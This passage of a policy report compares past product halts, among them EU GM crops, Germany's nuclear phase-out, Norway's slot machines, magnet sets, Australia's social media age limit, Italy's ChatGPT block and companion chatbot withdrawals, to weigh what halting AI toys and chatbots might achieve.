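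The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five governments, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products, but no law imposed the moratorium. There was little evidence of harm to people, but there were reasonable questions about wildlife, and mad cow disease had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in official assurances about food.

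The British government used the delay to study how growing GM crops affected farmland wildlife. In its farm-scale trials, farmers sowed a GM crop in one half of a field and an ordinary variety in the other, and ecologists counted weeds, seeds and insects. Results for three crops, published in 2003, showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape supported less wildlife than ordinary fields, while fields of GM maize supported more. The weedkillers that farmers used with each crop caused these differences, which tests of the food's safety would not have found.

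The EU adopted its labelling rules in 2003 and resumed approvals the next year. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay. But EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize approved before the moratorium, and they grow it mostly in Spain. Since 2015 more than half of the member states have used a new power to keep GM crops out of their fields. European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so some of the GM farming that Europe halted takes place in other countries.

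In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sound reason to think that the GM foods on sale were less safe than other foods. The long delay therefore probably did little for safety. It did lead to labelling, which matters to people who want to avoid GM food for their own reasons. It also shows that there can be almost no market left after a moratorium meets its stated condition and ends.

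### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's government and its nuclear plant operators agreed in June 2001 to phase out nuclear power, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) recounts. A later government extended the reactors' lives, then reversed itself after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 and quickly shut down almost half of them. The last closed in 2023. The danger of a reactor accident and the problem of storing waste were both real, but a tsunami in Japan was little evidence of how likely an accident was in Bavaria.

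*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data to estimate how other power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. It put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the underlying estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

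In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases to the closures since 2011. Over about 12 years, that is nearly 500 deaths a year, less than half the earlier figure. The estimates differ because nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it helped build support for wind and solar power, a benefit that is hard to include in such estimates.

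Even the lower cost estimates are hard to justify by the accidents avoided. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile.

The decision is also hard to undo because the operators have been dismantling the plants. Germany no longer had a working reactor when Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported in November that experts wanted the country to reconsider nuclear power.

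### Norway's slot machines

In the early 2000s Norwegians could play slot machines in shops, kiosks and petrol stations, and most callers to the national gambling helpline named the machines as their main problem. In 2003 parliament voted to give the state gambling company a monopoly on them. Private operators challenged the decision in court and lost, and the machines disappeared on July 1, 2007.

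Ingeborg Lund surveyed about 1,300 adults shortly before the removal and again in early 2008. In the second survey, they gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. She found no sign that players had moved to an illegal market or replaced the machines with other games. The study had no comparison group because the machines were removed everywhere at once, but the fall is consistent with a drop in calls to the helpline.

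A milder rule had already helped before the machines were removed. From July 2006 they could no longer accept banknotes, and surveys of teenagers recorded a fall of about a fifth in both slot-machine play and problem gambling. Removing the machines entirely probably did more, but only the extra improvement counts in favour of removal over the banknote ban.

By 2009, Norway's state gambling company was installing new machines that required a personal card, limited daily and monthly losses, and forced a break after an hour. Gambling also moved online. National surveys found that problem gambling rose from 0.9 percent of the population in 2015 to 1.4 percent in 2019, as foreign internet casinos advertised heavily. It fell to 0.6 percent in 2022. The removal seems to have worked well against the old machines, but it could not prevent a new product from causing the same problem.

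### High-powered magnet sets

Around 2009 American companies began selling sets of small, very strong magnetic balls as desk toys for adults, but children swallowed them. Two magnets in different loops of the bowel can pull together and tear holes in the walls between them, so a child may need emergency surgery. The mechanism of injury was certain, and surgeons could see the magnets on an X-ray.

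In 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission pressed companies to stop selling sets of small, powerful magnets. In 2014 it issued a standard that limited the strength of any magnet in these sets that was small enough to swallow, which in effect banned the popular sets. A federal appeals court overturned the standard in November 2016. The judges found that the agency had not shown how many of the recorded injuries came from these sets, or properly considered what users would lose.

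Researchers counted calls to American poison centres about children and magnets. The yearly average fell by 33 percent between 2008–2011 and 2012–2017, when the sets were mostly off the market. In 2018 and 2019, after the sets had returned, it rose by 444 percent. Parents may have become more likely to call, and the counts include other kinds of magnet, but neither seems likely to explain such a large rise. The agency issued a new standard in 2022. By then, it estimated that hospitals were treating about 2,400 children and teenagers a year for swallowing magnets.

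The court may have applied the law correctly, but some children lost part of their intestines during the years without a standard. That harm was far worse than the loss to adults who missed the sets, since they had many other pastimes to choose from.

### What made the difference

These six cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often halts succeed. They do suggest that the strength of the early evidence is a poor guide to whether a halt will turn out well. American regulators were right to ban CFCs in spray cans, though nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer. Germany phased out nuclear power after reactor accidents had happened, but the phase-out probably killed more people than it saved.

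What people turned to instead mattered more. Hairspray worked as well with a gas other than CFCs, and people without magnetic balls could fidget with something else. Germany replaced its reactors partly with coal, which harms people whenever it burns. The effect of halting AI toys would also depend on what replaces them. If a child who can't have a chatbot bear gets an ordinary bear, the halt resembles the one on CFCs. If she talks to a general chatbot on her father's phone, she may have swapped a product made for children for one that isn't. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

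It also mattered whether acting too late or halting needlessly would be harder to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a torn bowel can leave a child with lasting damage, so waiting for more proof risked harm that would be hard to reverse. Biologists could restart their experiments within months, but Germany can't easily rebuild its reactors. A halt on a toy is legally easy to lift, though Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that companies and customers may not come back.

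The recombinant DNA pause and the British crop trials both produced knowledge because someone had planned for them to do so. The effect of the magnet standard became clear by accident, when a court removed it and injuries rose. SB 867 will produce similar evidence only if someone records how children are doing in California and in states that still allow the toys, because poison centres don't track whether children make friends.

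Magnet sets are the closest match to AI toys. Small children can't judge the danger of either product, and most families lose little without it. But magnets injure children in a single way that doctors can see, and a regulator can measure a magnet's strength once and rely on the result. The worst suspected harm from an AI toy is slow and hard to trace, and the manufacturer can change the toy's behavior overnight. So although the success of the magnet standard is good evidence that such a halt can be enforced, it is weak evidence that halting AI toys will prevent harm.

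For adult companion chatbots, the slot machines are a better comparison, because the makers of both profit when users find it hard to stop, and the worst harm seems to fall on a minority. The restrictions on Norway's replacement machines are also much like California's time limits for minors. However, a slot machine gives a lonely player little that he couldn't find elsewhere, and authorities can physically remove it. A companion chatbot may be a user's main company, and if it is banned, he may be able to reach a foreign one within minutes, as Norwegian gamblers later did with foreign casinos.

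General chatbots have more in common with nuclear power. Their benefits are spread over many people, while the public remembers a few terrible incidents, so a government could easily underestimate the harm a ban would do. The comparison is limited, because a chatbot can't contaminate a region and no one has estimated how many people would die without chatbots. But Germany's mistake was to judge the danger of its reactors without giving enough weight to the danger of the coal burned in their place. To avoid a similar mistake, a government that wanted to ban general chatbots would first have to find out where people would take their medical questions instead, and whether they would get better answers there.

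## What happens when a digital product is withdrawn from its users

Authorities could physically remove magnet sets and slot machines. People can reach an online service from any phone, so a government or company that withdraws one has much less control over what its users do next. Some users stop, some get round the halt, and some switch to another service. The harm falls only if enough of them stop or switch to something safer.

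### Australia's age limit for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty, and under-16s may still watch anything a platform shows without a login.

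The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following 4,121 children and one parent of each for more than two years, using surveys, interviews and smartphone data. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), come from 803 children aged 10 to 15, who answered questions in November or December 2025, before the law took effect, and again in March or April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
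|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Fewer children had accounts after the law, but those who lost one often kept using the platforms. About 13 percent of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards, and most of these, 10 percent of the whole sample, were still using the platforms. About three in five children used social media every day both before and after the law.

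Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use of social media fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over, which suggests that the law had some effect. But the study's main test, which compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, could have detected only an enormous effect. For daily use, the test relied on 87 teenagers and estimated a difference of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other.

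Further surveys should provide better evidence. The regulator scheduled one for June and July 2026 and a larger one for the end of the year, when Barnes and colleagues also plan to question their teenage participants again. The six-month results do not seem to have been published by late October, when EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month results. Court hearings on challenges to the law were due in November.

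### Why so few teenagers stopped

Most children who kept their accounts didn't need a workaround. Of the 357 who still had one, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37 percent, the account already listed an age of 16 or above, and for 18 percent, an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, and 11 percent had help from a parent.

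The regulator, eSafety, therefore blames the companies, and in March it was investigating five platforms. To obtain a fine, it has to prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which involves analysing what steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost. The accounts stay open during this process.

The other explanation is social. For *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, including Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, surveyed 507 Australian teenagers in March and April. In the previous week, 63.8 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27 percent of its would-be users had stopped.

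In a second survey, the researchers asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 68 percent. If 27 percent of a school year complies, but only 20 percent are willing to comply when so few others do, some of those who gave up social media will go back. That leaves even fewer compliers and gives others a reason to go back too. The decline stops only when the share who comply equals the share who are willing to comply at that level. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate from the teenagers' answers that this happens at about 15 percent.

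The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance moved in the predicted direction, falling to about 5 percent two months later. Status may have contributed, since 44 percent of the teenagers thought those who complied were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5 percent thought they were more popular.

Being left out when others use a platform explains much of this. The law gave each teenager a reason to leave, but most of her friends were still on the platforms, so she would lose nearly as much by leaving as before. A partial halt can therefore fail even among teenagers who would prefer that nobody used the product. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest restricting access by school year instead of age, because on average nearly four in ten of a 15-year-old's classmates are already 16 and may use the platforms openly. They also favour time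 limits that a whole peer group adopts together. However, two of the researchers have a stake in a company that develops digital wellness tools.

Peer pressure matters so much only when the age checks are easy to pass. A girl whose accounts disappear, and who can't open new ones, doesn't have to decide whether to comply. Companies have barely enforced Australia's age limit, so the results so far are much weaker evidence about a limit that companies enforce well.

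Barnes and colleagues contrast Australia with Britain, where access to pornographic websites fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began, though VPN subscriptions surged. Giving up a pornographic website rarely means losing touch with friends. The same is true of companion chatbots, which people mostly use alone, so an age limit on them might hold better than one on social media. But a teenager who is attached to a chatbot has a separate reason to try to get around the limit.

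### What Australian teenagers lost, and whether they gained

Before the law took effect, 44 percent of the children in eSafety's sample expected it to affect them negatively. Three months later, 20 percent said it had, 12 percent said it had affected them positively, and 65 percent had noticed no effect. Some found it harder to make plans or missed group chats about sport and schoolwork, while others were glad to spend more time with their families. One teenager felt left out because friends still had Instagram, and thought it was unfair to miss out for following the rules.

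Some also lost a source of news. Western Sydney University's *Report reveals social media restrictions are jeopardising young Aussies' access to news* describes a survey of young Australians by researchers at three universities. About one in four under-16s said the law had significantly affected their access to social media, and half of these, or about one in eight under-16s, were getting less news. The researchers worry that teenagers who follow the news less will become less engaged citizens. How serious the loss is depends on the quality of the news they were getting and whether they find it elsewhere.

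The regulator, eSafety, found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. But the share of children using the platforms had fallen by only 4.4 percentage points, too little for this result to show that social media is harmless or that the law can't work. Even if everyone who stopped gained 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing, the average child would have gained only about 0.009. The smallest change that eSafety reported as significant on any measure was 0.09, ten times as large.

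The timing also makes the comparison difficult. The children answered the first survey near the end of the Australian school year and the second a few weeks into a new one, which is probably why they reported doing more homework in the second. Their moods may follow the school calendar too. The law took effect everywhere in Australia at once, so there is no similar group of Australian children without it to compare them with. Some hoped-for benefits, such as better friendships, would take longer than three months to appear.

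Even a well-enforced age limit might have only a small effect on the average child. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health. The same team's *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (2026) describes a separate study with four rounds of measurement. That study will be more informative about wellbeing if teenagers' social media use falls substantially in the meantime.

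### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after publishing clearer privacy information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age question for Italian users.

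The block was a natural experiment, because programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, showed more Italians turning to tools for evading the block. This suggests that programmers lost a couple of days finding a way round the block and then carried on.

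In a later version, with more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found mixed effects. For a short time after the block, less experienced programmers produced more and better code than before. Experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions that they couldn't easily recognise as poor. The two versions differ too much for either to be a reliable measure of ChatGPT's value. Programmers also rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, so the same block today would probably do much more harm.

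The block did little to stop determined Italians from using ChatGPT, but it was fairly effective at pressuring OpenAI. It was a moratorium with a stated condition for lifting it, and the company met enough of the authority's demands within a month. Some of the changes were modest. Users could lie when asked their age, for example, as many Australian children later did to keep their accounts.

### China's limits on children's gaming

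China could identify children much more reliably, because players had to register for online games with their real names and identity numbers. From November 2019, under-18s could play for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

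In a 2023 study in Nature Human Behaviour, David Zendle and colleagues examined the 2019 rule using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. The researchers considered this increase too small to matter, but they found no sign of the decrease the government wanted.

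The study's main weakness is that its records didn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If other companies' games were similar, every child in the country could have stopped playing without much effect on total playing time.

Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7 percent by September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. But its figures count a boy who plays on his grandmother's account as an adult, so some of the fall may come from children who borrowed an account instead of stopping. The company used face scans to catch them, which presumably stopped some. The 2021 rule probably did reduce children's gaming, though by less than Tencent's figures imply, and the study of accounts could easily have missed the reduction.

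### Companions that change or disappear

Users of a companion chatbot may lose the companion itself when the product is withdrawn, whereas social media users who lose an account can usually find their friends somewhere else. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companions had turned cold or were no longer the same person, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted information about suicide prevention.

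Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied users' reactions to the change and ran further surveys and experiments. Users who felt their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. Users also reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing various other products.

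In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1, but not for newer users. Similarly, a halt that closed a companion chatbot only to new users would spare the widower and leave the product with the people already most attached to it.

Another companion app, Soulmate, closed completely in September 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some grieved as though someone had died, others took it calmly, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Such a small group of volunteers can't show how common each reaction was, but the attempts to recreate a companion suggest that when one app closes, its most attached users may move to another.

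Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s more gradually. It announced the decision in October 2025, limited their chats to two hours a day at first, and ended them by November 25. It offered interactive stories and other creative features instead. The company had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10 percent of them gave their age as under 18. The Wall Street Journal described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters. Finding out whether a gradual withdrawal is kinder than a sudden one would require following the teenagers for some months, including those who moved to other apps or claimed to be adults.

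Users can also grow attached to a general chatbot. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Huiqian Lai, who analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest, found that some users had built GPT-4o into their work and others regarded it as a companion. The lack of choice was an important cause of their anger. A legal halt would also remove that choice, so legislators should expect a similar reaction.

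Supporters and opponents of a halt can both use this distress as evidence. It is a harm caused by the halt, and for a few users it may be dangerous. It is also evidence that the product creates strong attachment, which worries supporters of a halt. But distress doesn't show whether an attachment was harmful, since people grieve when a good friend moves abroad and smokers feel dreadful when they give up cigarettes.

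How former users fare after the distress has passed is more informative than the distress itself. If they are less lonely six months later than similar people who kept their chatbots, the attachment was probably harming them, and if they are lonelier, the halt took away something good. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using it, and those users became slightly less lonely. But they had volunteered and knew they could go back to it, unlike a widower whose companion chatbot has been permanently withdrawn.

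### Evasion, substitution and the total harm

A simple calculation shows how these responses combine. Suppose that a product does each user harm *h*. After a halt, a share *s* of users stop, a share *m* move to a substitute that does harm *k*, and the rest find a way round and suffer the same harm as before. The average harm per original user then falls by

*sh* + *m*(*h* − *k*).

Suppose *h* is 10, 30 percent of users stop, 20 percent move to a substitute, and the other half evade the halt. If the substitute does harm of 20, the average harm falls by 3 − 2 = 1, or only a tenth, but if it does harm of 30, the average rises by 1. So a halt that half of the users evade can still do some good, but a much worse substitute can cancel that benefit.

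The formula assumes that everyone suffers equally, which probably overstates the benefit of a halt. Occasional users of a chatbot will give it up easily, while those who depend on it will try hardest to keep it. If the 30 percent who stop were suffering a harm of only 2 each, the halt reduces average harm by 0.6 instead of 3. If those who switch to a substitute then suffer a harm of 20 instead of 10, average harm rises by 1.4 overall. The calculation also leaves out the benefits that people lose by stopping, and the people most willing to obey a rule may be those who were using the product sensibly.

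In Australia there is so far little sign of a large move to worse services. The children used messaging services more often and played online games slightly more, and more of them used Pinterest. The share using Kick, a live-streaming site, rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, or from about two children to nine. The regulator found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions than said they used them more. However, most of the children still had access to social media, so they didn't need a substitute.

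Evasion can also make a product less safe. A child who watches YouTube without an account loses any safety settings attached to it. The share of children on social media who used it without their parents' knowledge rose from under a quarter to a third, perhaps partly because some parents assumed the law had worked. A child who is hiding an account may be slower to tell a parent about a threatening message.

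Users have more ways to evade a halt on companion chatbots than one on social media. A banned social network is hard to replace because a user's friends have to move too, but a lonely person can switch to a foreign companion app alone. Someone with a good computer can also download an open model and run it at home, where no company monitors the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. A halt on the best-known apps could therefore leave their most dependent users with less protection than before. A three-year-old can't evade a halt on AI toys on her own, though her parents may hand her a phone instead.

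### Halting a product before or after it spreads

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change or stop a new technology fairly easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

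Australia acted late, after teenagers had been using social media for about two decades. They kept up their friendships on it, so each of them had a strong reason to stay. Italy acted only four months after ChatGPT's release, but that was also late in one sense, because enough programmers already relied on the chatbot that evasion began almost at once. When anyone can start using software in a minute, there may be very little time between learning that it might be harmful and finding that people depend on it.

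Collingridge recommended keeping mistakes easy to correct, by choosing technologies that people can change later and by looking actively for signs that a decision was wrong. He did not conclude that governments should stop every technology they don't understand. For a companion chatbot, his advice might mean limiting the number of users until the first studies are finished, or requiring the company to plan in advance how it would close the service without abandoning those who rely on it. Such measures are much easier to take at launch than after ten million people have signed up.

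Under Australia's age limit, 15-year-olds had to give up accounts they already had, but a child who is now 10 may reach 13 without ever having had one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that such children may be less attached to the platforms and may stay off them even if fewer of their friends do. In the regulator's study, parents of children aged 10 to 12 felt less pressure than before to allow what other parents allow, which is weak evidence for this. But if younger children copy older teenagers, each new group will join the platforms too, and the limit will remain as hard to enforce as it is now.

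The law may therefore seem to fail in its first year but work better for children who grow up under it. The same could be true of an age limit on companion chatbots, though it would come late for the many teenagers who have already tried them.
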